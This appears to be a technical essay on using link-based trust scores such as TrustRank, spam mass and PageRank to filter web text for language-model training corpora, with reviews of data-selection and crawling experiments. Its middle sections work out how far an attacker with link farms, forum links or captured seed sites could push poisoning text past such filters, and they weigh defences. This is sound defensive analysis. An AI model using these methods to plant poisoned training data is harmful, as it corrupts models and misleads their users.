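TrustRank ranks bad page 6 above three good pages, and Anti-Trust Rank gives good page 2 more distrust than bad page 8. The joint scores completely separate the good pages from the bad ones.

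Taken literally, the rule stops a site that receives trust first from ever taking in distrust, because its distrust is zero and its weight is 1. The reverse happens when distrust arrives first. Page 2 did end up with some distrust in the published example, so Zhang and colleagues presumably didn't start from the seed scores alone. Giving every site a tiny amount of both trust and distrust at the start would let strong distrust build up later.

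On the British hosts, they used 3,169 good seeds and 134 bad ones. On ClueWeb09, they took the labels from a text-based spam filter and used a random 5% of the labelled pages, more than seven million, as seeds. No team could check that many by hand, but a corpus builder could also get seeds from a text classifier. The joint method left the least spam in the top buckets of both collections, however many buckets they counted.

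The joint method works less well for choosing what to delete. When Zhang and colleagues flagged the most distrusted hosts in the British collection, from the top 1% to the top 30%, precision stayed below about 40%, so most of the flagged hosts were good. On ClueWeb09, precision stayed below about 80%, where 59% of the labelled pages were spam to begin with. The joint method beat Anti-Trust Rank on both collections, but its precision is still low for deleting text.

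Combining the scores didn't solve the forum problem either. One ClueWeb09 bucket contained many forums and blogs with both high trust and high distrust, and both the subtraction rule and the joint method pushed them far down the ranking. Forums and blogs are a major source of ordinary conversation and practical advice, so losing them would noticeably reduce that kind of text in a corpus.

### Spam mass

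Spam mass, which Gyöngyi and three co-authors proposed in 2006, doesn't use bad seeds. It is the share of a site's PageRank that comes from spam, and Castillo and Davison describe how to estimate it from a large core of good sites:

spam mass(p) = (PageRank(p) − core score(p)) / PageRank(p)

The core score comes from running PageRank with the usual allowance for sites in the core and no allowance for the rest. This gives the part of each site's PageRank that started in the core. The rest of a site's PageRank counts as suspicious, including any that came from good sites outside the core.

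The seven-page web used to explain TrustRank shows why the core must be large.

| Page | Kind | Spam mass, core of pages 2 and 4 | Spam mass, core of pages 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | good | 68% | 26% |
| 3 | good | 76% | 34% |
| 4 | good | 52% | 20% |
| 5 | spam | 63% | 37% |
| 6 | spam | 75% | 59% |
| 7 | spam | 75% | 59% |

When the core contains all the good pages, every spam page has a higher spam mass than every good page. If it contains only two of them, spam page 5 has a lower spam mass than good pages 2 and 3. Page 1 scores worst because no page links to it, so its PageRank consists entirely of its own allowance. The same would happen to every good site outside the core that no page links to.

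Castillo and Davison therefore recommend a core about ten times as large as TrustRank's seed set that includes many kinds of good sites, not only the best. Even with such a core, spam mass makes sense only for sites with a substantial PageRank, where the question is which sites supplied it. Zhou and Pei (2009), in *Link spam target detection using page farms*, report that their method, which examines the pages that contribute to a target's PageRank, beat spam mass in precision and recall on a real dataset.

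### A rule for a training corpus

Wrongly removing a good site does less harm to a corpus than to a search engine, because a model usually has other sources on the same subject, while people looking for the site can no longer find it through the search engine. But even a low error rate removes many good documents from a large corpus. In the NAVER test with the best seeds, the method wrongly flagged about 1,030 of 797,718 normal pages, or 0.13%. At that rate, it would remove some 12 million good documents from the 9.7 billion left after deduplication in the *Olmo 3* pipeline.

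The 12 million lost pages would come disproportionately from forums, blogs and other sites that let people post, because distrust falls most heavily on them. Losing that many pages at random would hardly matter in a corpus of that size. It is therefore better to keep the trust and distrust scores separate, because a site that scores high on both needs different treatment from a site that scores high on neither. Neural networks can learn from both kinds of label at once, but a simple table is easier to check.

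| | Little or no distrust | High distrust |
|---|---|---|
| **High trust** | Keep, with the usual text filters | Check page by page |
| **Little or no trust** | Judge by text alone | Drop if the site and known bad sites link to each other, otherwise check page by page |

The page-by-page check needs no propagation. A program can drop any page that links to a blacklisted spam site and keep the host's other pages. In the NAVER sample, 99% of the links from other sites into spam sites came from pages that people had labelled as spam, so this rule would have made few mistakes there. But it would remove a good article with a spam comment under it, unless the program first separates comments from the article.

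The rule suits lists of spam sites much better than lists of misinformation sites, because journalists and fact-checkers link to misinformation sites to criticise them. Pages that link to misinformation sites should go to a text classifier or a human reader instead of being deleted. Before dropping anything, a developer should also read a sample of the rejected hosts, sorted by type and language, to see whether the filter is removing most of the forums.

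## How much one link, seed or attacker can change the scores

Most of the spammers in these tests wanted to rank higher in search results, so they built links to raise their PageRank. An attacker who wants to plant text in a training corpus, and knows that the developer filters by trust, would try to raise their sites' trust scores instead. They can create any number of sites and link them in any pattern, but they can't make other people's sites link to theirs. This limits how much trust they can collect, and the limit follows from the TrustRank formula in a few lines.

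### The attack-link bound

An attack link runs from a site the attacker doesn't control to one the attacker does. It carries the linking site's trust divided by that site's number of outgoing links. Let F be the sum of these amounts over all attack links, and let A be the total trust of the attacker's sites. If none of those sites is a seed, their trust can come only from attack links or from one another:

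A ≤ α·F + α·A

The last term is the most the attacker's sites can pass among themselves, which happens when every one of them links only to the others. Solving for A gives

A ≤ α/(1 − α) · F

With α = 0.85, the attacker's sites together hold at most 5.67·F of trust. This limit doesn't depend on the number of sites, so ten thousand sites can hold no more trust than two.

In the seven-page web that Gyöngyi and colleagues used, the three spam pages ended up with 0.24 of the trust. They lost much of it because page 6 linked to a good page and page 7 linked to nothing. If the spammer had made the three pages link only to one another, page 4's trust would have been 0.125, and the spam pages would have held 5.67 × 0.125 = 0.71. The share is so large because page 4 links only to page 5, so its trust is not divided.

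An attacker can't get around the bound by linking back to the sites that link to them, even though this raises those sites' trust and therefore F. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time* (Hopcroft and Sheldon, 2008) uses the reasoning below to analyse a closely related score. The attacker's links don't affect where the person who clicks links at random, and jumps back to a seed about one time in seven, goes until that person first reaches one of the attacker's sites. After that, the person visits 1/0.15 = 6.67 sites on average before jumping, counting the one they arrived at, and the attacker can at best receive all of those visits. The bound therefore still holds if we calculate F with the attacker's outgoing links deleted.

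### How many sites get through

A developer who filters by trust keeps the hosts that score at least some threshold τ. Each of the attacker's sites that passes uses up at least τ of their trust, so the number that pass is at most

α·F / ((1 − α)·τ)

Suppose the attacker gets one link from a site with trust of 10⁻⁶ and 200 outgoing links. Then F = 10⁻⁶/200 = 5 × 10⁻⁹. If the threshold τ is 10⁻⁹, at most 28 of the attacker's sites can pass. For comparison, the average trust in a graph of 240 million hosts is at most about 4 × 10⁻⁹.

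The attacker can nearly reach this limit. The site that receives the link gets at least 0.85·F, or 4.25 × 10⁻⁹, over four times what it needs to pass. If it links to 24 other sites, and those link only to one another, all 25 pass.

The count assumes that the attacker can't move τ. Dropping the lowest tenth of hosts works well for graphs of different sizes, but it lets an attacker lower τ by adding low-scoring hosts. Common Crawl's graphs include hosts that the crawler never fetched, so an attacker can probably add nodes just by linking to made-up host names. With 30 million such names in a graph of 240 million real hosts, the lowest tenth could be entirely fake, and every real spam site would pass. It is safer to rank only the hosts that the crawler reached and keep a fixed number of them, say the top 20 million, so that an extra fake site gets in only by outscoring a real one.

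### Link farms under PageRank and under TrustRank

Plain PageRank has no such limit. In Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, the best possible link farm has one target page and k helper pages. Every helper links to the target, and the target links back to them. With λ for the PageRank that reaches the farm through links from outside, the target's score is

p = 1/(1 − α²) · [α·λ + (1 − α)(α·k + 1)/N]

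PageRank gives every page an equal allowance, so each helper page in a link farm adds about 0.46/N to the target's score, where N is the number of pages in the graph. With 10,000 helpers, the target scores about 4,600/N, or 4,600 times the average page's score, even if no outside page links to the farm.

TrustRank gives no allowance to sites that aren't seeds, so the last part of the formula disappears. Writing F for the trust that attack links carry, the target's score becomes

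t = α·F/(1 − α²)

Without helpers, the target would get α·F, so the farm multiplies its trust by 1/(1 − α²), or about 3.6. A single helper that exchanges links with the target produces the whole gain. Dummy sites let a spammer dilute distrust, but beyond the first one they add nothing to the target's trust. Dropping self-links from the graph also limits the gain, because a site that linked only to itself would hold 5.67·F alone, instead of the 3.06·F it can reach with a helper.

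Spam mass uses this difference between the two formulas to find farms. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina report that when they applied it to the AltaVista sites, about 95% of the 25,000 sites it flagged were targets of very large farms.

Spammers can join their farms. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina compared three ways of joining two farms and found the same total PageRank in each, so the links between the farms only changed how much went to each target. The same holds for trust, where an alliance can hold at most 5.67 times its combined F. But a spammer with one good attack link can sell trust to others, so the person who got the link may not have written the text.

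Honest sites can also gain a lot by linking to one another. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, Carlos Castillo and Vicente López tested this on 310,486 Spanish websites (in *First International Workshop on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web*, ed. Davison, 2005). They changed the links among 242 sites that an agency had certified for quality, then recomputed PageRank. The average site in this group originally ranked above 77% of all sites. Joining the group in a ring raised this to 93%, and linking every site to every other raised it to 99%. Adding only 5% of the possible links, about ten per site, still gave 98.5%.

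Baeza-Yates and colleagues also proved that such a group can multiply its PageRank by at most 1/0.15, or about 7, and by less if it already has good links from outside. The attack-link bound has the same factor, since the trust arriving from outside is α·F and the total is 1/(1 − α) times that. A search engine or a corpus builder could look for groups that come close to this factor, but Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina warn that such groups may be bloggers who often refer to one another.

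### Why the scores need seeds at all

*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proved that no symmetric formula for scoring sites can be sybilproof. A symmetric formula depends only on the pattern of links, not on which site is which, so it uses no hand-chosen seeds. In the paper's strict sense, a formula is sybilproof if nobody can improve their own position by creating fake identities, or "sybils".

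Farach-Colton, Farach-Colton and colleagues (2018), in *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense*, give a simple argument for a similar result. Suppose a spammer copies every page and link on the web. The two copies look identical, so a formula that uses only links can't distinguish the real one, and at least one copy must get at least half of the total score. That copy might be the spammer's, so the spammer can get half of the score without a link from anyone else. Seeds solve this because they exist in only one of the copies.

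TrustRank isn't sybilproof either, since one fake helper can multiply a site's score by 3.6. Hopcroft and Sheldon remove this gain by scoring each site by the probability that a person clicking links at random reaches it before jumping back to the start. A site's own outgoing links can't affect its own score, because they matter only after the person has arrived. They proved that a site can't use its own links to overtake any site with at least twice its score.

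This helps a search engine, where spammers want one page at the top of the results, but it does little for a corpus filter. After reaching one of the attacker's sites, the person can still go on to visit the attacker's other sites, so the total has the same limit as before, which is 28 sites in the example.

EigenTrust, which scores users of file-sharing networks, has the same weak point. It applies a similar calculation to users' ratings of one another, starting from a few users whom the operators trust in advance. Fake users gain little by praising one another, but if a few honest users give good ratings to dishonest ones, a whole group of dishonest users can gain trust.

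### What different links are worth

The value of an attack link varies greatly with where it comes from. The table assumes 178 equal seeds, α = 0.85 and τ = 10⁻⁹. It also assumes that each seed has only its own allowance of trust, 0.15/178 or about 0.00084. A seed that also receives trust from other sites is worth even more to an attacker.

| What the attacker has | Most sites that can pass |
|---|---|
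| One link from an ordinary site (trust 0.000001, 200 outgoing links) | 28 |
| One link from a seed with 10,000 outgoing links | about 480 |
| 800 links from the ordinary site, which has 200 others | about 4,500 |
| Control of the ordinary site | about 6,700 |
| One link from a seed with 60 outgoing links | about 80,000 |
| Control of a seed | 5.6 million |

In the row with 800 links, an attacker posts 800 different host names on a forum or in a comment section and so gets 80% of the trust the site passes on. A developer could count all links to one registered domain as a single link when dividing a site's trust, so that the attacker would have to pay for 800 domains to get the same share.

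The limit for an attacker who controls an ordinary site is the site's original trust divided by 0.15. Farach-Colton and colleagues proved this for the case with a single seed. Control gives an attacker much more than a link does, because the attacker can delete all the honest links and keep the trust.

Seeds with few outgoing links are particularly dangerous. *Improved Distortion and Spam Resistance for PageRank* (Farach-Colton, Goldberg and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of this work, points out that the sites such a seed links to are very profitable for a spammer to take over, even if they are otherwise obscure. This is a good reason to pick seeds by inverse PageRank, which favours sites with many outgoing links. A directory that links to 10,000 hosts gives each of them little trust, so one bad entry does limited damage.

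### One seed more or less

The averaging behind Topical TrustRank also works for single seeds. With 178 equal seeds, a site's trust score is the average of the 178 scores it would get if each seed in turn were the only one. Replacing one of k seeds therefore removes at most 1/k of the total trust and adds at most 1/k elsewhere. The absolute changes across all sites add up to at most 2/k, or about 1.1% of the total trust for 178 seeds. *SpamRank*, a 2005 workshop paper by András Benczúr and three co-authors, also uses this averaging property of PageRank.

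This may sound reassuring, but 1.1% of the trust can decide the fate of a great many sites. A small site may depend on a single seed for its whole score and drop to zero when that seed goes. Replacing a seed can also do much more harm than good if the new one belongs to an attacker. With s of the k seeds under the attacker's control, the bound becomes

A ≤ α/(1 − α) · F + s/k

One captured seed directs at least 1/178 (0.56%) of all the trust if the attacker keeps everything inside their own sites. The seed must keep 15% of this share, and at τ = 10⁻⁹ the rest is enough for about 4.8 million other sites. The February 2026 crawl reached 45.5 million hosts, so the attacker's sites could in principle make up a tenth of them. The real number would probably be much smaller, because the crawler would have to find and fetch the sites first.

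A larger seed set reduces the damage that any one seed can do. With 20,000 seeds, a captured one supports about 50,000 sites instead of 5.6 million. But the total damage depends on the fraction of seeds that are bad. The 95 spam sites among the 20,005 seeds in the Swiss test together directed 0.47% of the trust, nearly as much as one bad seed out of 178 would. Large sets are safer only if the people who check them keep the error rate down, or if the bad seeds belong to unrelated spammers, who are less of a threat than one attacker who owns the same number of seeds.

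A developer can measure each seed's influence before relying on a seed list. The usual score t is the average of the scores tₛ from running the calculation once with each seed s alone, so with k seeds, the score without seed s is (k·t − tₛ)/(k − 1). A program can then count the documents that would drop out of the corpus without each seed. The seeds with the highest counts need the closest monitoring.

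### Documents per host

The bounds limit how many sites an attacker can get through but not how much text each site contains. A program can fill one host with a million different pages, and a few hundred documents may be enough to poison a model. The obvious answer is a cap of c documents per host. The number of documents from the attacker's hosts is then at most

c · α·F / ((1 − α)·τ)

With the single link from an ordinary site and a cap of 1,000, the attacker gets 28,000 documents into the corpus. Keeping the attacker below 250 documents would require a cap of about ten, which would also limit the English Wikipedia to ten articles. A flat cap strict enough to stop poisoning would therefore badly damage the corpus.

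A better rule allows each host one document for every u of trust. The attacker can then place at most α·F/((1 − α)·u) documents, regardless of how many hosts they spread them over. The final *Olmo 3* mix has 3.15 billion documents. If u is 1 divided by that number, the same attack link lets the attacker place at most 89 documents.

A host with trust t below u shouldn't automatically get one document, because an attacker could create any number of such hosts and get a document from each. A program can instead keep one document from the host with probability t/u, which preserves the limit on average. A host with a third of the necessary trust would then get a document one time in three.

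Setting quotas in proportion to trust would exclude a lot of useful text, because a host's trust doesn't match how much useful text it has. A good forum with trust of 10⁻⁸ would contribute 31 documents, although it may have 100,000 worth reading. Hosts that serve fonts and scripts collect a lot of trust but have no text to contribute, so the corpus would be far smaller than 3.15 billion documents. A developer can compensate by multiplying every quota by ten, but the attacker's 89 documents then become about 890. It seems reasonable to use quotas only for hosts with little trust and to set higher limits by hand for a few thousand large sites that people have checked.

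None of these limits covers text that an attacker posts on somebody else's site, because the attacker needs no attack link to do this. A cap on the number of documents per site helps a little if the program picks them at random. If 1% of a forum's pages are planted, a cap of 1,000 lets in about ten of them.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Researchers have proved results about some possible safeguards, mostly for search rather than training data. The rest follow from the bounds above, and nobody seems to have tested them on a real corpus.

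Lowering α quickly shrinks the attacker's total, which is at most α/(1 − α) times F. The table also shows how many sites one link from a seed with 60 outgoing links can support, again with τ = 10⁻⁹.

| α | Most trust the attacker can hold | Sites from one link on a seed | Trust that travels more than four links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 5.67·F | about 80,000 | 44% |
| 0.70 | 2.33·F | about 66,000 | 17% |
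| 0.50 | 1.00·F | about 47,000 | 3% |

Lowering α protects least where the attacker can do the most damage. It leaves seeds with more trust, so links from them carry more of it. For a captured seed, α makes no difference, and the limit stays at 5.6 million sites. Good sites far from any seed also lose nearly all their trust when α is lowered. The developer would have to lower τ to keep them, which would let in more of the attacker's sites. Lowering α a little may be worthwhile, but it isn't much of a defence.

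An untested safeguard is to cap each seed's contribution to a site's score at τ/3, where τ is the passing threshold, so that a site needs support from at least three seeds to pass. A captured seed could then no longer bring in millions of sites that have no other support. But the cap hardly affects attack links on popular sites. Trust from nearly every seed reaches a large forum, so a link from the forum carries a little trust from each of them, and the sites it links to appear to have support from many seeds. The cap also removes good sites that only one seed reaches, which would include many in small languages.

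**Requiring separate groups of seeds to agree.** A developer can divide the seeds into three groups, score sites separately from each, and keep a site only if it passes in at least two. A captured seed in one group directs about 1/59 of that group's trust, enough for 17 million sites to pass there. But each of those sites must also pass in one of the other two groups. If the captured site has trust of 0.000001 in each of them, like any other site that isn't a seed, at most about 13,000 of the attacker's sites get through, instead of 5.6 million. A captured government agency's site would let more through, because many sites link to it and it would have much more trust in every group.

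Farach-Colton and colleagues studied a stricter version, which they say Google used. It computes scores from each of k trusted sites separately, takes the lowest score for each site, and scales the results so that they add up to 1. They proved that a spammer still has to take over sites that already have substantial scores, though the guarantee is weaker than for a single trusted site by a factor of about 3k, or about nine for three trusted sites. The main benefit is accuracy, because scores from one trusted site are much too high around that site and taking the minimum removes the excess.

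Their proof assumes that nobody can capture the trusted sites, but that risk is what makes separate seed groups attractive for a corpus. It also assumes that a person clicking at random can get from any site to any other, and could soon be almost anywhere. That can't be true of a host graph where three-quarters of the hosts have no outgoing links. The theorem is encouraging, but it doesn't settle how well seed groups would protect a training corpus. Using the lowest score also drops every site that any one group fails to reach, whereas requiring only two of three groups to reach a site would drop fewer.

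A developer could wait before counting new links, ignoring any that don't appear in two graphs some months apart. Site owners delete spam comments and clean up hacked pages, so many attack links don't last long. If half of them disappear each month, only one in eight survives for three months.

Many honest links would also fail this test, because so many drop out of the graph from one month to the next. Comparing graphs that each cover three months should lose fewer. An attacker can wait as long as the developer does, and someone who buys an expired domain gets its old links too. Sites that are only a few weeks old would have no trust yet, so their text would have to be judged on its content alone. The delay is only a proposal here, but it would be easy to test on Common Crawl's past graphs.

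**Watching the most valuable sites.** Farach-Colton and colleagues argue that a good formula isn't enough, because someone also has to make the important sites hard to take over. When there is a single trusted site, they show that the effort spent watching each site should be proportional to its score. A developer who worries more about planted links than about site takeovers can sort the sites by trust divided by number of outgoing links, which measures how much an attacker gains from one link on each. A person can then go down the list and check whether strangers can post links on each site. Where they can, deleting that site's outgoing links from the graph slightly lowers the trust of the honest sites it links to and removes the attacker's best opportunity.

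## Selecting training text by link scores

The simplest way to use document trust scores is to drop every document below a threshold and train on the rest. This treats a host just above the threshold like the best host in the graph, and a host just below it like spam.

A less strict method keeps each document with a probability that rises with its host's score. If that probability were proportional to trust, a host with a score of 10⁻⁵ would keep its documents at 10,000 times the rate of a host with 10⁻⁹. Ranks work better because they don't span so many orders of magnitude. For example, a host that outranks 90% of the others could keep 90% of its documents. This sampling reduces coverage of rare subjects without removing them entirely, but it also lets in some spam.

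A developer can also mix documents from the top and bottom of the ranking. This makes more sense for centrality than for trust, because a low centrality score only means that a site is obscure.

A filtering pipeline can also use link scores to set a quality classifier's threshold for each host, for example 0.3 for well-trusted hosts and 0.7 for hosts that receive no trust. People can then review the few large hosts where the link and classifier scores disagree most.

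Developers already combine several of these choices for text scores. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of language models, describes a composite score built from several ratings of each document. The pipeline drops the worst 25.8% of web samples, sorts the rest into buckets and samples from the buckets at different rates. To place the boundaries, the developers compared pairs of documents near each candidate boundary without seeing the scores, and looked for boundaries where the documents on either side clearly differed in expected training value. A trust score could be added to such a composite as another rating.

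### Keeping what a trusted place links to

The simplest trust rule keeps a page if a trusted site links to it. In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least three. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen then built a public copy of this collection, called OpenWebText. This method in effect uses Reddit as the only seed, extends trust by one link, and relies on votes instead of a reviewer. It selects individual pages, so including one article doesn't add the rest of its site.

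The main problem with OpenWebText is its small size. It has about eight million documents, and the final *Olmo 3* mix has roughly 400 times as many. OpenWebText also covers only what Reddit's mostly English-speaking users shared.

Developers used Wikipedia's citations in a method that scales better. They trained a classifier to distinguish pages that Wikipedia cites from random web pages, then ran it on the whole crawl. Meta listed a classifier of this kind among those it tried for Llama 3 in 2024. The links are used only to choose training examples, so any page that reads like a cited one can pass, including one that nobody links to or one written to deceive.

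Both methods are now mostly out of use. Li, Fang and colleagues compared different examples of good text for the DataComp-LM classifier. OpenWebText2, a larger successor to OpenWebText, led to a model score of 34.7. A mix of Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books, which imitates the examples OpenAI used for GPT-3, led to 37.5. Both scores were well below the 41.0 from the examples they chose. They didn't test pages that Wikipedia cites.

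They also tried adding trusted collections directly, making Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, research papers and code a third of the training text. This raised the score of a model trained on C4, an older and loosely filtered web dataset, from 23.7 to 25.9, but lowered the score of a model trained on their own best selection from 31.1 to 29.9. Trusted sources seem to help most when the rest of the corpus is poor.

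Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nemotron-CC* that strict text classifiers that remove 90% of the data leave too little for training runs as long as Llama 3.1's 15 trillion tokens. They combined three classifiers and sorted documents into five quality tiers instead of making a single cut. A strict threshold on trust scores would cause the same shortage.

### Training on bands of PageRank

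The most direct test of a link score is to train one model on well-linked text and another on poorly linked text. Li, Fang and colleagues split their cleaned web text into five equal bands by PageRank score, using Common Crawl's host graph and leaving out text from hosts missing from the graph. They trained a separate model with 1.4 billion parameters on 28.8 billion tokens from each band. The models' scores below are averages over 22 tasks, rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 100.

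| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| Top fifth by PageRank | 26.1 |
| Second fifth | 27.3 |
| Middle fifth | 26.6 |
| Fourth fifth | 26.3 |
| Lowest fifth | 27.1 |
| Sample of all five | 27.8 |

The scores don't rise or fall steadily with PageRank, and the lowest band beat the highest by one point. Li, Fang and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that a one-point gap between two models of this size is within the normal variation between runs, so the order of the bands may mean nothing.

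Every band scored lower than the sample of all five, and the bands' average of 26.7 is about a point below it. One explanation is that each band contains a narrower mix of sites, and any gain in quality is too small to make up for the lost variety. The model trained on all five bands may also have been a little lucky, since a similar baseline elsewhere in the paper scored 27.5. A text classifier compared with that baseline reached 30.2, a gain more than twice as large as the widest gap between bands.

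### Mixing central and obscure hosts

If variety matters, a mixture of well-linked and poorly linked text might work better than either alone. Badoni and colleagues tested this with WebGraphMix, using the same training recipe and two measures of centrality. Betweenness counts how often a host lies on the shortest paths between other hosts. Katz centrality counts all the paths that lead to a host, giving less weight to longer ones. The table shows plain accuracy in percent, averaged over 23 tasks, so the numbers aren't comparable with those for the PageRank bands. A model trained on a random sample scored 39.8%.

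| Share of text from central hosts | Betweenness | Katz |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 40.5 |
| 25% | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| 50% | 41.4 | 40.8 |
| 75% | 41.0 | 41.0 |
| All | 39.4 | 39.2 |

Training only on central hosts was slightly worse than random with both measures, which agrees with the result for the top PageRank band. Selecting by eigenvector centrality, which the team used in place of the closely related PageRank, gave 39.6. An even mix of central and obscure text gave the best result. Badoni and colleagues suggest that models learn widely reusable patterns from central hosts and specialised knowledge from obscure ones.

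The gain of 1.6 points is probably an overestimate, because it is the best of ten settings. The average of all ten is 40.3, half a point above random text. More than half of the gain comes from three of the 23 tasks. One of them, a set of logic puzzles from the American law school entrance test, has 230 questions, so its gain of 5.7 points is about 13 more correct answers. With a smaller model of 412 million parameters, the best mixture scored 32.6, against 32.5 for random text.

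The claim that central hosts help with reasoning is weaker still. The paper reports a gain of 1.4 points over random selection on four reasoning tasks. But the per-task scores for random selection in an earlier draft by Badoni and colleagues average 19.6, not the 19.0 in the summary, so the gain is 0.8 points. One of the tasks has only 32 questions, and one more correct answer there would raise the four-task average by 0.8 points.

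### Adding a text classifier

The mixture on its own did worse than the DataComp-LM text classifier, which scored 42.3. Using both raised the score to 43.8, the best result in the paper. WebOrganizer, which sorts documents by topic and format and adjusts the proportions, scored 43.4 with the same classifier, but it required training 512 small models first.

Whether the links deserve credit for the extra 1.5 points depends on how the two scores were combined. For each document, Badoni and colleagues rescale the link score c and the text score q by subtracting the highest value and taking the exponential. For the central half of the mixture, they multiply the results:

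exp(c − c_max) · exp(q − q_max) = exp(c + q) · constant

Ranking documents by this product is the same as ranking them by c + q. The text score q runs from 0 to 1. The link score c, a host's betweenness, is 0.198 for Facebook and 0.025 for the English Wikipedia, but between 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻⁵ for most hosts, so it noticeably raises the sum for only a few giant hosts. The obscure half is ranked by the quotient instead of the product, which is the same as ranking by q − c. Both halves should therefore consist mostly of the documents that the text classifier scored highest.

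The results fit this reading, since all the combined settings scored between 42.8 and 43.8, whatever share of the text came from central hosts. More than 60% of the gain over the classifier alone comes from two tasks on which the classifier-only model scored near chance (21.9% on a five-choice test and 50.8% on yes/no questions). So if the team applied the formula as printed, the experiment gives little evidence on whether links add to a text classifier. A fairer test would convert both scores to ranks before combining them.

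The earlier draft also lists the ten hosts with the highest betweenness, which shows the kinds of sites that can score well when no seeds are used. Three little-known sites, toptohigh.com, articlement.com and kingranks.com, rank above the English Wikipedia. The sample text from one is about business marketing, and the sample from another advertises a shuttle service from Denver to Vail. Another top-ten host, gmpg.org, publishes a small technical standard that many blog templates link to automatically.

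### Choosing which pages to fetch

Links also affect which pages are available to a filter, because Common Crawl chooses what to fetch mainly by harmonic centrality. The experiments with PageRank bands and mixtures both started from Common Crawl text.

In *Craw4LLM*, Yu, Liu and Xiong (2025) tested whether following links is a good way to collect training data. They simulated three crawlers on a stored collection of 900 million English pages. Each crawler started from 10,000 random pages and collected 20 million, choosing each new page from the links it had already found. One prioritized pages with the most incoming links, one chose at random, and one prioritized pages that the DataComp-LM classifier scored highest. They then trained a model with 411 million parameters on each collection and compared these models with one trained on text from the top tenth of all 900 million pages, as ranked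 by the same classifier.

| Next page to fetch | 20 million pages collected | 40 million collected, best half kept |
|---|---|---|
| Most incoming links | 69.5% | 83.3% |
| Random | 78.1% | 87.7% |
| Highest text score | 95.3% | not tested |

Crawling by incoming links was worse than crawling at random, even though the simulated crawler knew in advance how many links in total pointed to each page, which a real crawler would not. Yu and colleagues estimate that the link-based crawler would need to collect 96 million pages to match the text-led crawler. The text-led crawler has to download pages before scoring them, but even counting all those downloads, it needed only 48% as many pages.

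The "best possible" model in this test is only the best according to one classifier. A different selection might train a better model, so 95.3% doesn't mean that only 4.7% is left to gain.

They found that a page's text score was correlated with the average score of the pages one and two links away from it. Good text, at least as this classifier defines it, therefore tends to link to good text. This is encouraging for seeded trust, which depends on that tendency. Counting incoming links can't use this pattern because it ignores which pages the links come from.

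Ostendorff, who works for Common Crawl, simulated crawls on pages it had already fetched, using ten classifiers to decide which pages were good. When the crawler could fetch only a tenth of the pages, ordering hosts by harmonic centrality found between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many good pages as random order, depending on the classifier. A crawler given each host's share of good pages in advance would find 4 to 8 times as many. Ordering by centrality also cut the number of top-level domains (endings such as .com or .pl) from 422 to 223, which probably means less text from small countries.

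Sampling pages from each host worked much better than choosing hosts by centrality. The crawler fetches three pages from every host, scores them, and then fully crawls the hosts with the best samples. This collected up to 7.8 times as many good pages per fetch as crawling every host to the same depth, though the ratio fell to 1.7 as the budget grew. Crawling the most central hosts deeply was hardly better than crawling all hosts equally. The comparison somewhat favours sampling, because the same kind of classifier score was used both to pick the hosts and to measure the result. Still, the quality of a three-page sample had a correlation of 0.53 with the quality of the host's other pages, while correlations between centrality and text quality ranged from −0.09 to 0.21.

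Common Crawl's actual choices show the same weakness. Across 5.65 million hosts in one 2024 crawl, the share of a host's known pages that the crawler had fetched was almost uncorrelated (−0.08) with the share of those fetched pages that were good. Ostendorff estimates that the crawl left 58 million good pages unfetched, assuming that each host's unfetched pages resemble its fetched ones. About 62% of these pages were on 6.5% of the hosts, many of which were news publishers and scholarly archives. Common Crawl set out to sample the web broadly for many purposes, so its crawler can work as intended and still miss pages that would be useful for training language models.

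*Data Scout* (2026) describes a crawler that uses a similar idea. It probes a subdomain and crawls it deeply only if the probe finds relevant pages. The text it collected was 70 times as relevant to mathematics as a matched sample of general web text, and 82 times as relevant to astronomy. Most of the gain came from deep pages on hosts already in Common Crawl. A link score for the host can't help find these pages, because the host is already in the graph and the crawler has to decide how deeply to crawl it.

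### Why the results differ

No study found that favouring the best-linked text helps much, and several found that it does slight harm. The studies differ on how much harm it does and on whether some use of centrality is worthwhile.

Mixing languages can weaken or reverse the correlation between a host's centrality and its text score. For example, four hosts in order of rising centrality might be two German hosts with text scores of 0.25 and 0.35, then two English hosts with scores of 0.001 and 0.01. The score rises with centrality within each language, but the two most central hosts have the lowest scores. Ostendorff found this pattern with the DataComp-LM classifier, which scores non-English pages far higher than English ones. Its scores had a correlation with harmonic centrality of −0.083 across all hosts and +0.064 among English hosts. For a classifier of educational value, the correlation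 was 0.122 across all hosts and 0.237 among English hosts.

Yu and colleagues used only English pages, so language can't explain their crawling result. Their choice to count links to single pages probably matters more. The most linked pages on a site are often its front page, contact page and terms of use, which contain little worth learning. Scoring whole hosts avoids this problem.

Classifiers of "quality" can disagree strongly. The DataComp-LM classifier's scores had a correlation of −0.459 with those of one of the *Nemotron-CC* classifiers. Ordering hosts by PageRank found 0.73 times as many good pages as random order according to the DataComp-LM classifier, but 1.56 times as many according to the *Nemotron-CC* one. The choice of classifier can therefore determine whether centrality looks harmful or mildly useful. Comparing trained models is a better test, though Ostendorff didn't train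 any.

**Model size.** Li, Fang and colleagues compared ten ways of selecting text at several model sizes. Results at 6.9 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with those at 412 million and 0.96 with those at 1.4 billion. Small models are good enough to distinguish a strong method from a weak one, but an advantage of a point or less can easily vanish or reverse at a larger scale. The crawling test used a small model, but its gaps were wide. The centred scores were 15.6 for the crawler that followed incoming links, 17.5 for the random crawler and 21.3 for the one guided by text.

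A selection method scores better on benchmarks if it picks text that resembles them. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) does this on purpose, by training a classifier to find web documents similar to benchmark questions. The DataComp-LM classifier may get some of the same advantage by accident, since its examples include many questions with answers. Link scores don't have this advantage. Trusted sources might also matter most for accuracy about obscure subjects, but most of the benchmarks test common knowledge or reading skills, so they would barely reflect a gain there.

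### An experiment for seeded trust

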